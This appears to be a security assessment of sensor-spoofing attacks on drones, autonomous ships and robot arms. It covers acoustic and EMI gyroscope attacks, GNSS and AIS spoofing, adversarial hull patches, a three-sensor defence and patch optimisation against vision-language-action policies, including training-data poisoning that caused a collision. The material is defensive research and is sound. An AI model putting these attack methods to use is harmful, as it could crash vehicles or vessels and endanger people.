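A drone's gyroscope is a chip containing a tiny vibrating mass. When the drone rotates, the mass moves sideways, and the chip converts the amount of movement into a rate of rotation. Sound at the mass's natural frequency can also move it, causing the chip to output a false rotation rate.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues first showed that sound could bring down a drone by making its gyroscope resonate. They exposed 15 models of gyroscope to sound from a consumer speaker, and seven resonated. The other eight aren't necessarily safe, because the data sheets for five of them list resonances that the team couldn't find.

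They then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker 10 cm above each gyroscope. The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software compares the measured rotation with the commanded rotation and drives the rotors to reduce the difference. It also reacts to changes between readings, so readings that jump back and forth cause especially large corrections. The software didn't check or filter the readings, and the rotor commands swung between their minimum and maximum values.

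The second drone kept flying. Its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, so the false readings affected its heading, which its compass also measured, but not its tilt. A compass isn't a dependable backup, though. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that used sound and magnetic signals to falsify a drone's gyroscope, accelerometer and compass at once.

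Distance is the main limit on the 2015 result. The team calculated that the attack would have failed beyond about 17 cm with their speaker, but that a much more powerful loudspeaker could work from 37.6 metres. This matches the range of nearly 38 metres that Xu and colleagues list for attacks on motion sensors. The team did not fly a drone at that distance. Their calculation assumes that sound weakens only by spreading out, but air also absorbs high-pitched sound, and a real attacker would have to keep the loudspeaker aimed at a moving target. For the warehouse drone, a loudspeaker hidden on a rack is a more realistic threat than one across the building.

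Later attacks do more than add noise. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists some that use sound to make gyroscopes and accelerometers output false values chosen by the attacker. This could be more useful to an attacker than a crash, but the sound must still suit the particular sensor.

### Electromagnetic interference with a sensor's data link

An attacker can also corrupt sensor data on its way to the flight computer. Wires and circuit boards act as unintended antennas, so a strong enough radio signal can change the voltages that represent the data.

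Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, demonstrated electromagnetic signal injection on a drone. They covered parts of the circuit with foil to find where the signal entered, and found that the control board acted as the antenna. Each board was most sensitive at one particular frequency, whichever sensor they connected to it. The attack therefore affects more sensors than the acoustic one. It corrupted the gyroscope, accelerometer, compass and barometer readings together, so the filter had no intact motion sensor to rely on.

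For safety, the team mounted a self-built drone on a frame that let it hover and rotate but not fall. With the transmitter 0.44 or 2.4 metres away, some rotors stopped briefly and the drone flipped. The false readings disturbed the rotor commands within 0.025 seconds, the shortest interval the team could record. In a separate simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground in 1.07 seconds, almost exactly the time an object takes to fall that far. From that height, software that needs half a second to recognise the attack would have little time left to recover.

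Most of these tests used cheap hobby boards, which are much easier to disturb than commercial ones. The two commercial boards needed 47 and 98 times as much power, and the team's strongest signal affected one of them from only half a metre away. The team estimates that disturbing the commercial boards from 100 metres would take well over a hundred kilowatts, but did not test the attack over long distances outdoors. For now, the attack is more plausible as a vehicle-mounted weapon against drones than as something a passer-by could carry.

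*Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, a web page about tests of this kind, explains why flight evidence is scarce. Radio regulations required the experimenters to work in a shielded chamber, which also blocked satellite signals. Without those signals, one of their drones couldn't hover, and the other drifted over a wide area and could hover only at 15 metres or higher.

Erba and colleagues describe a variant in which a single false command changes the sensor's own settings, for example by suspending its measurements. The effect lasts after the attacker stops transmitting or is out of range. With ArduPilot's multirotor software, this stalled the state estimate, and the drone crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from its path. The researchers tested the stages of the attack in different environments, so the study is weaker evidence about a complete attack on a passing drone.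 The false command could also come from a malicious component installed before delivery, which would be a supply-chain attack under the first-boundary rule, not an environmental one.

### A moving pattern that looks like drift

Many drones hold position with a downward-facing camera that measures optical flow, the apparent movement of the image. The University of Padua's *Drones security and Privacy* explains that the software assumes the ground is still, so it treats any movement in the image as movement of the drone.

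Suppose the drone moves at velocity $v$ and a pattern covering the ground moves at velocity $u$. The software then estimates the drone's velocity as

$$\hat{v} = v - u$$

A drone that is trying to hover drives $\hat{v}$ to zero, which happens when $v = u$. The drone therefore follows the pattern while its software reports that it is holding still. A pattern moving at 0.2 m/s would carry the warehouse drone one metre in five seconds, far enough to reach a rack.

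In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the attack on two consumer drones and used simulation to study how well an attacker could distort the motion estimate. They also proposed a defence that looks for the motion shared by most points in the image and discards the other points. That should help against a small moving patch, but probably not against a pattern that covers most of the view.

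Covering most of a drone camera's view gets harder as the drone climbs. A camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip of ground 2.3 metres wide from 2 metres up and 23 metres wide from 20 metres up. A drone that is indoors or about to land is therefore much more exposed than one at cruising height. Outdoors, sunlight would also wash out most projected images.

A newer version of the attack targets visual SLAM, software that builds a map from camera images while tracking the camera's position in it. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) projected moving patterns onto a screen 0.8 to 1.3 metres from a fixed camera. After 30 seconds, a widely used open-source SLAM program estimated that the camera was up to 252 metres from its starting point.

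It is less clear how much of the camera's view the screen must fill. In simulation, the error caused by one pattern fell from 81 metres to 13 when the screen's share of the view fell from 54% to 46%, but another pattern still caused an error of 93 metres at 46%. With the real camera, every pattern that the program could track caused errors above 120 metres at all distances. The researchers suggest that the real camera saw more of the screen than the simulated one did.

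Their only flight test was a simulation, in which a drone flew towards a screen in a warehouse and strayed about 70 metres from its intended altitude. No ordinary warehouse is that tall, so the figure shows that the error grew unchecked but is a poor guide to where a real drone would end up. The simulation also used a simplified model of drone motion and took the drone's position from the camera alone. In the test with the real camera, an IMU would have contradicted the result, because the stationary camera appeared to move 252 metres in 30 seconds, an average of 8.4 m/s. The researchers recommend adding an IMU or lidar for this reason. The assessor should therefore check whether the warehouse drone's software compares the camera's estimate with IMU data, not just whether the drone has an IMU.

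### Satellite positioning: jamming and spoofing

A GNSS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. For satellite $i$, it measures a range

$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - x \rVert + b$$

where $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ is the receiver's position and $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock, expressed as a distance. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

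**Jamming** drowns these signals in noise, leaving the receiver without a position. Xu and colleagues exclude it from their survey, *SoK*, because it gives an attacker little control and is generally easy to detect. It can still be dangerous. The shielded chamber in the electromagnetic tests had the same effect as perfect jamming, and one drone couldn't hover there even before an attack began. A ship has more time to respond, but if its autopilot needs a position to follow a track, a person or another system has to take over steering.

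**Spoofing** replaces the satellite signals with false ones. Civilian signals have generally carried no proof of origin, so a receiver can lock onto a stronger imitation. The attacker then changes the apparent distances to the satellites, or the satellite data sent with the signals, and the receiver calculates a position the attacker has chosen. The equipment can be small and cheap. Xu and colleagues cite an attack on cars that used a pen-sized transmitter costing $223.

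Steering a drone this way is much harder than giving it one wrong position, because the attacker has to keep adjusting the signal as the drone moves. If the attacker shifts the reported position 10 metres east, for example, a hovering drone flies about 10 metres west to correct the apparent error. Erba and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 which found that taking control of a drone is challenging and requires changing the false signal in real time.

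A clumsy attack may trigger a fail-safe instead. ArduPilot switches to landing if the difference between the filter's predictions and its measurements stays above a threshold for more than a second. This check catches sudden jumps better than slow changes. Landing isn't always safe, and Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues point out that the drone may land somewhere dangerous or where the attacker can take it.

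Spoofing can also affect bystanders. Receivers that lock onto the same spoofing transmitter all calculate roughly the same position, regardless of where they are. The false signals all travel the same path from the transmitter to a given receiver, so the extra distance is the same for every signal and changes $b$, not $x$. Two ordinary receivers on one ship are therefore not independent evidence of its position, and if their antennas are 100 metres apart but they report the same position, that is a sign of possible spoofing.

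### A ship that drifts while its display shows it on course

The most dangerous kind of false position changes slowly. Suppose a ship's autopilot follows a straight track, and an attacker adds a sideways error $e(t)$ to the reported position. If $y$ is the ship's true distance from the track, the autopilot receives $y + e(t)$ and steers to keep that sum at zero. The ship's true distance from the track then becomes

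$$y(t) = -e(t)$$

If the error grows by 0.1 m/s, the ship is 180 metres off its track after 30 minutes, while the display shows it exactly on track. If there is a rock 180 metres to the side of the track, the critical duration is 30 minutes, which is how long the crew has to notice the error.

A limit on how far the ship may stray doesn't help if the limit is checked using the same reported position, because the error calculated from that position is zero throughout. The drift also takes 50 seconds to exceed 5 metres, which Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues give as the usual error of satellite positioning.

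To detect the drift, the ship needs a measurement the attacker hasn't changed. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the general approach, which is to predict a robot's next state from its commands and compare the prediction with each sensor's reading. How soon this would reveal a drift depends on how accurate the prediction and the other sensors are.

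**Inertial sensors** register the ship's real sideways movement, which the satellite receiver doesn't report. The software integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant acceleration error $\epsilon$ produces a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon t^2$ after time $t$. The table assumes an error of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity. Cheap sensors are often worse, and expensive marine ones can be much better. The last column assumes a seabed that slopes 1 metre in every 50 across the ship's track.

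| Time since the attack began | Distance off track | Error of the inertial position | Difference from charted depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 m | 2 m | 0.1 m |
| 5 minutes | 30 m | 45 m | 0.6 m |
| 10 minutes | 60 m | 180 m | 1.2 m |
| 30 minutes | 180 m | 1,620 m | 3.6 m |

The inertial position is more accurate than the false satellite position for the first 200 seconds, while the ship is less than 20 metres off track. After that, the inertial error is larger than the satellite error it is supposed to reveal. Like the warehouse drone's IMU, the ship's inertial sensor is better at detecting a sudden jump than a slow drift. The calculation leaves out errors in the sensor's measured tilt, which would make the inertial position less accurate.

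The ship's compass and speed log give an earlier but ambiguous clue. At 5 m/s through the water, the ship only has to point about 1.1 degrees away from its planned course to move sideways at 0.1 m/s. In the navigation software, the ship then points slightly to one side but appears to travel along its planned course. A weak current across the track would look the same, so a crew or a program could easily attribute the difference to a current.

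**Radar fixes** don't accumulate error in this way. The radar measures the distance and direction to a charted object, such as a headland, and the software calculates the ship's position from these measurements. If the fix is accurate to 50 metres and the alarm is set to a difference of 100 metres, it will sound after about 17 minutes. Direction is usually the less accurate measurement, and an error of one degree moves a fix by 87 metres when the object is 5 km away. This check needs a fixed object within radar range, which a vessel far from land may not have.

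**Depth soundings** work without landmarks. The ship measures the water depth and compares it with the charted depth at its reported position. With the slope assumed in the table, the difference reaches 2 metres after 17 minutes, which should be noticeable if the chart is good and the software corrects for the tide. Over a flat seabed, or one that slopes only along the direction of travel, the depths would match even though the reported position was false.

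An assessor can therefore mark on the chart where each check works. The risk is highest where no check works and a hazard lies close to the track. In open ocean, a ship 180 metres off its track may be in no danger.

### False AIS messages

AIS was designed to let ships inform one another, and an ordinary AIS message contains no proof of who sent it. Three different failures can therefore look alike on another vessel's screen:

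- A ship with a jammed or spoofed GNSS receiver transmits a missing or wrong position, because AIS normally takes its position from that receiver.
- A crew deliberately falsifies its own ship's identity or position, or switches the transmitter off.
- An outsider broadcasts messages about a ship that is somewhere else or doesn't exist.

Only the third requires an attacker to forge AIS messages. The first is a side effect of an attack on another system, and the second may be an attempt to hide from the authorities rather than to mislead nearby vessels. But if a robot relies on AIS to avoid collisions, all three can cause the same wrong manoeuvre.

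The effect on the control loop depends on how the vessel predicts encounters. Typically, the software extends both ships' courses and calculates how close they will pass. If it predicts a gap of 400 metres but the other ship's reported position is wrong by 180 metres, the real gap could be as small as 220 metres. An invented ship ahead could make the vessel slow or turn, possibly towards a real hazard. The attacker would have to keep up a believable track long enough to trigger the manoeuvre, but wouldn't need to be nearby, because ships exchange AIS messages over many kilometres.

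A ship invented through false AIS reports produces no radar echo, which is the main limit on the attack. A missing echo doesn't prove the report is false, because small wooden or plastic boats also reflect radar poorly. It may be sensible for a vessel to slow down and check again before accepting or rejecting the report. The surveys give no success rate for this attack on vessels, so the assessor has to test how the vessel responds.

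### What incidents on crewed ships can show

Guo, Kim and colleagues cite a 2013 demonstration of GNSS spoofing in which false GPS signals were used to take control of a yacht worth millions. They also state that Iran used spoofing to bring down an American surveillance drone in 2011, but American officials disputed that account, so it is much weaker evidence than a planned experiment. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues report that spoofing has since affected marine systems outside experiments.

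The yacht demonstration matters because the false signals changed where the vessel went, as well as the position shown on its chart. But the yacht was crewed, not autonomous, so the result doesn't show how a program with its own cross-sensor checks would respond.

Reports of interference at sea often rely on AIS tracks, which can make jamming, spoofing and forged messages hard to tell apart. The typical signs below follow from how the systems work, and a single incident can have several causes.

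| | GNSS jamming | GNSS spoofing | Forged AIS message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the affected ship's own display | Missing or frozen | Present but wrong | Correct |
| What other ships see on AIS | No position, or an old one | A false position, perhaps shared by several ships | A false position for a real ship, or an invented ship |
| What a nearby ship's radar shows | The ship's true position | The ship's true position | The real ship's true position, or no echo for an invented one |

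A cluster of ships appearing at the same point on land suggests spoofing. A single track that disappears is harder to interpret, because the cause could be jamming, a fault or a crew that has switched off its transmitter. AIS tracks are seldom enough to identify the cause without the ship's own receiver logs. They also can't show whether ships were the intended target, since interference aimed at aircraft or drones reaches ships too.

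Incidents on crewed ships are good evidence that ordinary marine equipment receives false signals or loses real ones. To judge an autonomous vessel from them, the assessor also has to know how the crew responded. If the crew noticed a mismatch on the radar, looked out of the window or steered by hand, the autonomous vessel needs its own way to do the same. Without one, an incident that only inconvenienced a crew could run the autonomous vessel aground. An uneventful voyage through an area of interference is therefore poor evidence that an autonomous vessel would be safe there if a person was steering.

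## Vessels: attacks on cameras and radar

On an uncrewed vessel, software has to check the camera, radar and AIS receiver against one another. Researchers have tested attacks on this comparison much less than attacks on cars or drones. Most of their vessel experiments use edited images, and two of the main studies use views of boats from the shore or from above, not from another vessel.

### How an uncrewed vessel finds other craft

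Each sensor supplies information the others lack. A camera with an object detector can identify the type of craft and its direction, but a single camera measures distance poorly. Radar measures distance and direction, and over several turns of the antenna it also gives course and speed, but it can't tell a fishing boat from a yacht of similar size. AIS gives a craft's name, type and dimensions, but only if its operator reports them honestly, and many small boats don't have to carry it.

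Large ships have a plotting aid that converts radar echoes into tracks. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022) describe its standard rules in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*. The aid acquires a target when an echo appears in 5 of 10 consecutive antenna rotations, so a single false echo has little effect. It declares the target lost after 9 rotations without an echo. If the antenna rotates once every 2.5 seconds, acquiring a target takes at least 10 seconds and losing it takes about 22.

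The software then calculates when and how closely each target will pass. If $r$ is the other craft's position relative to the vessel and $w$ is its relative velocity, the time and distance of closest approach are

$$t_{\text{CPA}} = -\frac{r \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\text{CPA}} = \lVert r + w\,t_{\text{CPA}} \rVert$$

A negative time means the two craft are already moving apart. The aid raises an alarm if the predicted pass is too close and too soon.

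To combine the sensors, the software must match each camera box with the radar echo and AIS report from the same craft. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, use a matrix to convert a position on the radar display into a position in the camera image. The conversion is approximate, so they accept a match with a probability that falls as the distance between the two positions increases.

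The vessel's response when its sensors disagree is just as important. One false contact can stop a vessel that reacts to any single sensor. If the vessel instead reacts only when two sensors agree, an attacker may make it ignore a real boat by hiding that boat from one of them.

### Early tests on a vessel's own camera

The vessel that the same team tested in 2023 had no second sensor to check the first one's readings against. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) proposed a procedure for attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The testers agree on the scope, gather information, try attacks, rank them by likelihood and effect, report them, and test again after the owner makes repairs.

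They applied it to Bauza, an experimental vessel operated by the University of Plymouth. When Bauza loses contact with its operators, it relies on an object detector and one forward-facing camera. It continues its mission unless the detector finds an object, in which case it stops until the link returns. An attacker could therefore strand the vessel by making the detector report a false object, or let it sail on towards a real boat by hiding that boat from the detector.

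To hide a boat, the team used black-box access to the detector to compute a patch for the boat's wheelhouse. Their program repeatedly varied a set of patterns and kept those that most reduced the detector's confidence. In rain, waves and difficult light, the detector found the boat with a confidence of 0.57, but missed it when the patch was added. The team added the patch to the image digitally and reported no success rate. This single example, in which detection was already weak, shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

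The team did test a different attack physically on the water. They tampered with the training data so that the model would misclassify any vessel with a particular multicoloured pattern on it. When they put a printed copy of the pattern on another boat, the uncrewed vessel hit that boat. Under the first-boundary rule, this counts as an attack on the model's supply chain. The trial is good evidence that a camera error can cause a real collision at sea, but it doesn't show that a printed pattern would fool a model nobody had tampered with.

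### Distance, weather and large hulls

Distance limits the effectiveness of a patch on a small boat more than anything else. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied shore cameras that watch approaching craft, and attacked only boats whose detection box measured at least 32 pixels on its shorter side. A typical patch spanned 35% of that side, or about 11 pixels on the smallest boats.

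With the 60-degree, 1,920-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a boat 3 metres tall appears at least 32 pixels tall only within about 156 metres. The heavy vessel in the stopping example needs 300 metres to react and stop. At that distance, the boat would be about 17 pixels tall and the patch about 6 pixels across. A 4K camera would double both pixel sizes. The attacker therefore needs a patch that works at very low resolution, because by the time the camera can resolve it clearly, the vessel is too close to stop. The boat itself is also harder to detect when it is only 17 pixels tall.

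The effects of **weather** are less consistent. In the Plymouth trials, salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the detector and the attack, and the position of the sun also mattered. Larger, brighter patterns worked from further away. Reifschneider simulated these conditions on images and found that severe glare or spray raised the share of boats hidden by a patch by up to 22 percentage points, while a rough sea made little difference. That share excludes boats that the simulated weather hid without a patch.

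The two results probably differ because the attacks had different goals. The tampered model had to recognise its pattern, so droplets that blurred it hindered the attack. A hull patch only has to push the detector's confidence below a threshold, and bad weather may already have lowered it almost that far.

**Large hulls** fill more of the picture, but an attacker can usually cover only a small part of one. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, added patches to overhead images of ships. With white-box access to three sizes of the same detector, they made it miss ships with a success rate of 49% to 58%, which was 39 to 50 percentage points higher than with random patterns (7% to 11%). Patches computed on one size of the detector and tested on another succeeded 31% to 50% of the time.

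They consider these rates low compared with attacks on detectors for ordinary photographs. They suggest that the patches are small relative to the ships, so they rarely cover the features the detector relies on. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the patch size. They set the patch to 0.12 of the ship's size. If that is a ratio of lengths, a 100-metre ship would need a patch 12 metres across. They didn't test the patches physically. Their overhead view is also more relevant to drones and satellites than to a vessel's own camera, which sees a hull from the side.

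Reifschneider's patches were digital too. None of these maritime studies tested a printed adversarial patch afloat against a model that nobody had tampered with.

### A defence that compares three sensors

After the single-camera tests, Walter and colleagues built a system that compares the camera, radar and AIS. They call the approach Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR). Three detectors read the camera image, the radar display and the AIS display. Each contact starts with its detector's confidence, $C_0$, and then goes through three checks:

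1. Do other sensors report a contact where they should?
2. Do the positions match?
3. Do the sizes match?

The third check covers an attacker who broadcasts a false AIS report of a tanker and places a buoy at the reported position to produce a radar echo. The team had found that such a combination could fool a basic fusion system. The final confidence is

$$C = \min\Big(\max\Big(C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta_k s_k,\; 0\Big),\; 1\Big)$$

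where $s_k$ is $+1$ if the contact passes check $k$ and $-1$ if it fails, and $\delta_k$ is an adjustment chosen by the developer. With a starting confidence of 0.6 and adjustments of 0.2, a contact that passes all three checks ends at 1 and one that fails all three ends at 0. The system doesn't remove suspicious contacts. It displays the score to a remote operator.

The team recorded the sensor data aboard Bauza and added the attacks to it digitally. The table gives the mean squared error of the confidence (lower is better), where the correct confidence is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

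| Test | Detectors alone | DFCR | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | None |
| Pixels altered to create false radar and AIS contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch that creates a false vessel on camera | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | None |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | None |
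| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | None |

The test that produced the perfect score against patches favoured the defence. The attacker had white-box access to the camera's detector but couldn't change the radar or AIS data. All the patches created false vessels, and Walter and colleagues say that much of the protection probably came from the lack of a matching contact on those sensors. They suggest that DFCR could also help against patches that hide real vessels, but they didn't test this. It might make matters worse, because a real boat that the camera misses could fail the first check and have its radar confidence lowered.

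Even without an attack, DFCR probably assigned too little confidence to some real contacts. Its average error was lower, but its errors varied more. The reported range implies that at least one confidence value for real contacts was 0.23 or lower, below the team's detection threshold of 0.3.

The error rose from zero with one false contact to 0.51 with three, although the team writes that more contacts give the system more information and improve its performance. With three, DFCR reduced the error by only 20% compared with the detectors alone. One possible reason is that a false AIS contact and a false radar contact can confirm each other.

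Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, defended better than DFCR against altered pixels. Walter and colleagues object that it can erase small, distant boats, and that other researchers have designed attacks to survive it. Both are good reasons not to rely on compression alone. The pixel attack is unlikely in practice, because the attacker has to edit the images inside the vessel's computer.

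### How far radar can be trusted

DFCR depends on the assumption that radar is very hard to falsify, but the evidence for this is thin. Walter and colleagues simulated false radar contacts by adding them to recorded displays, so they didn't measure how hard it is to create them at sea. They cite two earlier studies of attacks on radar, but those concern software that recognises targets from detailed radar signatures, not the radar a ship uses to avoid collisions.

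Longo and colleagues attacked the radar picture from inside the ship. Its navigation instruments share a network, and the network's two main protocols don't verify who sent a message. Malware installed during maintenance, for example, could delete or add vessels in the radar data as it travels from the antenna to the display. The malware could then send matching data to the other instruments, making the false picture harder to notice. The researchers demonstrated the attacks in a simulated environment.

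The attacker has to break into the network first, so this is not an environmental attack. It still affects the defence, because sensors that share a network are not fully independent. An intruder who can change both the radar and the AIS data can make both show the same nonexistent ship. The assessor should trace the cables to find out whether the fusion computer gets its radar data directly or over the shared network.

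None of these studies fooled a marine radar through its antenna. It may still be possible, since researchers have spoofed other radar from 26 metres away, according to the 2022 survey by Xu and colleagues. An attacker can also put a reflecting object in the water, which produces a genuine echo without electronics.

### Shore cameras and disguised boats

In Reifschneider's study, the camera is on shore rather than on a vessel. It watches boats approaching a port, and the attacker is an uncrewed boat carrying explosives. The defender wants to know whether an approaching craft is what it appears to be, and an uncrewed vessel may need to know the same.

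An attacker can use a hull patch to hide the boat or to make the camera label it as a harmless type, such as a fishing boat. Reifschneider tested both uses on 33 to 37 images per detector. The patches hid boats in 18% to 23% of attempts with white-box access, and in 18% to 29% when the attacker used a different size of the same detector. The rate fell to 5% to 8% against a detector with a different design. The study did not test a plain panel of the same size, so it is unknown how much of the patches' success came from their pattern.

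None of the 420 attempts to obtain a harmless label succeeded. Reifschneider contrasts this with an earlier study in which patches made a detector label cars as buses more than 90% of the time. Smaller targets or less training data might explain the difference, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The attempts reused the same few dozen images and one method of computing patches, so they don't rule out a better attack.

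A hidden boat is easier to defend against than a disguised one, because it still appears on radar. A presence check, which raises an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection, should catch it. A disguised boat passes that check because the camera detects it. Disguise also requires no knowledge of the detector. Reifschneider cites attacks in the Red Sea that used real fishing boats, and boats carrying dummies that looked like crew.

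### Checking whether a boat moves like its type

Reifschneider's defence compares the camera's label with the boat's movement. A boat labelled as a pleasure craft should move like one, and the attacker can't change the radar track without changing how the boat moves. The defence has two parts. A speed check raises an alarm if the boat is unusually fast for its type. A closing-rate check does so if the boat approaches the protected site unusually fast. The closing rate is

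$$c = v \cos\phi$$

where $v$ is the boat's speed and $\phi$ is the angle between its course and the direction of the site. Pleasure craft often pass a port at high speed but seldom head straight for it that fast. For this type, the speed limit came out at 21.9 knots and the closing-rate limit at 10.9 knots. Reifschneider set the limits from harmless traffic alone, aiming for a false alarm on 5% of encounters.

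No public recordings of real attacks were available, so Reifschneider took recorded approaches by harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. Reifschneider used AIS tracks in place of radar data. The table gives the results for boats labelled as pleasure craft that began their attack within 4 nautical miles.

| Simulated attack | Closing rate | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
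|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the site, 15 knots | 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Straight at the site, 20 knots | 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| 60 degrees off, 20 knots | 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 70 degrees off, 30 knots | 10 knots | 99% | 27% |

Most of the low figures are false alarms that the recorded part of the track would have triggered even without the attack.

The third row shows how an attacker can evade both checks by taking a slower, indirect route. A boat that starts 6 nautical miles out and stays below the closing-rate limit needs at least 31 minutes to arrive. If it turns straight towards the site at 1 nautical mile, the closing-rate check catches it in 93% of cases, but the median warning is only half a minute.

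The camera contributes less to these results than one might expect. When Reifschneider used one closing-rate limit for all types of boat, the check still caught 91% of direct approaches at 15 knots and 90% at 20 knots. A port could therefore get most of the benefit from radar alone, at least against direct attacks.

**False alarms** may decide whether the method is usable. The closing-rate check alone flagged 4.3% of harmless encounters. Counting an alarm from either check raised that to 4.9% and caught 93% to 94% of the direct approaches in the table. At a port with 200 harmless encounters a day, 4.9% means about ten false alarms a day. If a real attack came once a year, operators would have to deal with nearly 3,600 false alarms between attacks.

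The rate also depends on the traffic. Among pleasure craft it was 12.3%, so 200 of them would produce about 25 alarms a day. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to decide which boats to examine first, not to stop boats automatically.

The simulated attackers changed speed instantly and didn't weave, and the study assumed that the software always matches each camera detection to the right track. These simplifications make the detection rates optimistic for a busy port. Reifschneider didn't test the method aboard a moving vessel, whose own speed would change every closing rate and require new limits.

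### Rules for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships at a session on 13–22 May 2026, according to the American Bureau of Shipping's *Brief* (2026). The code has been in force since 1 July but is not mandatory, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms.

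IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes a goal-based code that requires the cargo ships it covers to be as safe and secure as conventional ones. The code covers remotely operated and autonomous ships, even those with a crew aboard, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's analysis of the draft text, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. A small research vessel like Bauza appears to fall outside the code.

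Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. A working group is due to plan a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code, starting in December 2026.

The same session in May accepted VDES, a newer radio system, as an alternative to AIS. If a vessel uses VDES, the assessor should ask whether the equipment verifies who sent each message, which AIS does not do.

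Because the code sets goals, a supplier's statement that a ship complies with it doesn't show that anyone has tested the ship against a patch, a disguised boat or a false radar contact. Classification societies, which certify ships' construction and equipment, have their own rules. The assessor should ask the vessel's society which cyber-resilience rules apply, and whether those rules cover false signals through the sensors or only intrusions into the ship's network.

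## Robot arms run by learned policies: patches in the workspace

Based on the earlier checks on pixels and timing, a robot arm seems easier than a car, drone or vessel to fool with a printed pattern. An arm run by a learned policy has a further weakness, because one neural network turns the camera images into movement.

### From camera images to movement

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's next movement, and a learned policy is one trained on recorded demonstrations of tasks. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot". At each step it receives the instruction, the latest camera images and the arm's joint angles. The images usually come from a fixed camera overlooking the table and another on the arm's wrist, although some robots have only the fixed one.

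*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA, an open-source model that several of these studies attack, works. An image network summarizes each part of the picture as a list of numbers. A second network converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and the task together. The final stage outputs seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it.

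A diffusion policy instead starts with random numbers in place of movements, and a network removes the randomness step by step until a usable series of movements remains. The camera images guide every step. RDT, a model for two-armed robots, works this way, and another widely used model, π0, uses a related technique called flow matching.

In a modular driving system, an error has to pass through the tracker and the planner before the car moves wrongly. A learned policy has no such stages, so a patch that changes the network's output changes the commanded movement. The attacker's computation is also simpler, because with white-box access they can calculate directly how each colour in the patch affects the movement command. The arm's controller still runs after the policy, and Lu and colleagues note that its smoothing can partly compensate for a wrong decision.

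### What the attacker optimises

The attacks use a version of the formula for adversarial patches:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c,\,l,\,t}\Big[J\big(\pi(A(p,x,l,t),\,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ a camera image and $c$ the written task. As before, $A$ adds the patch $p$ to the image at position $l$ under the simulated viewing conditions $t$. The score $J$ measures how well the result serves the attacker's goal. Some attacks calculate $J$ from the network's internal values instead of its final output. None of these patches relies on text that the model reads and obeys, which is a separate attack.

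To make a task **fail**, the attacker chooses a $J$ that measures how far the patch moves the policy's output, regardless of direction.

Lu and colleagues use this goal for a universal patch, meaning one pattern for many tasks and models. They mainly push the image network's internal values away from normal, because they found these values to be related across models. If one model's values are roughly a linear function $A^\star$ of another's, then

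$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change the patch causes in the attacker's model, $\Delta g$ is the change in the unseen model, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the least that $A^\star$ can stretch any change, and $\varepsilon$ covers whatever the linear function misses. A large enough change in the first model therefore guarantees some change in the second. The guarantee is empty if $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero, and their linear fit explained only about 65% of the variation. The idea does seem to matter in practice, though. Without this part of the objective, a robot under attack completed 86% of its tasks instead of 62%. Removing any one of three other refinements changed the result by only one or two percentage points.

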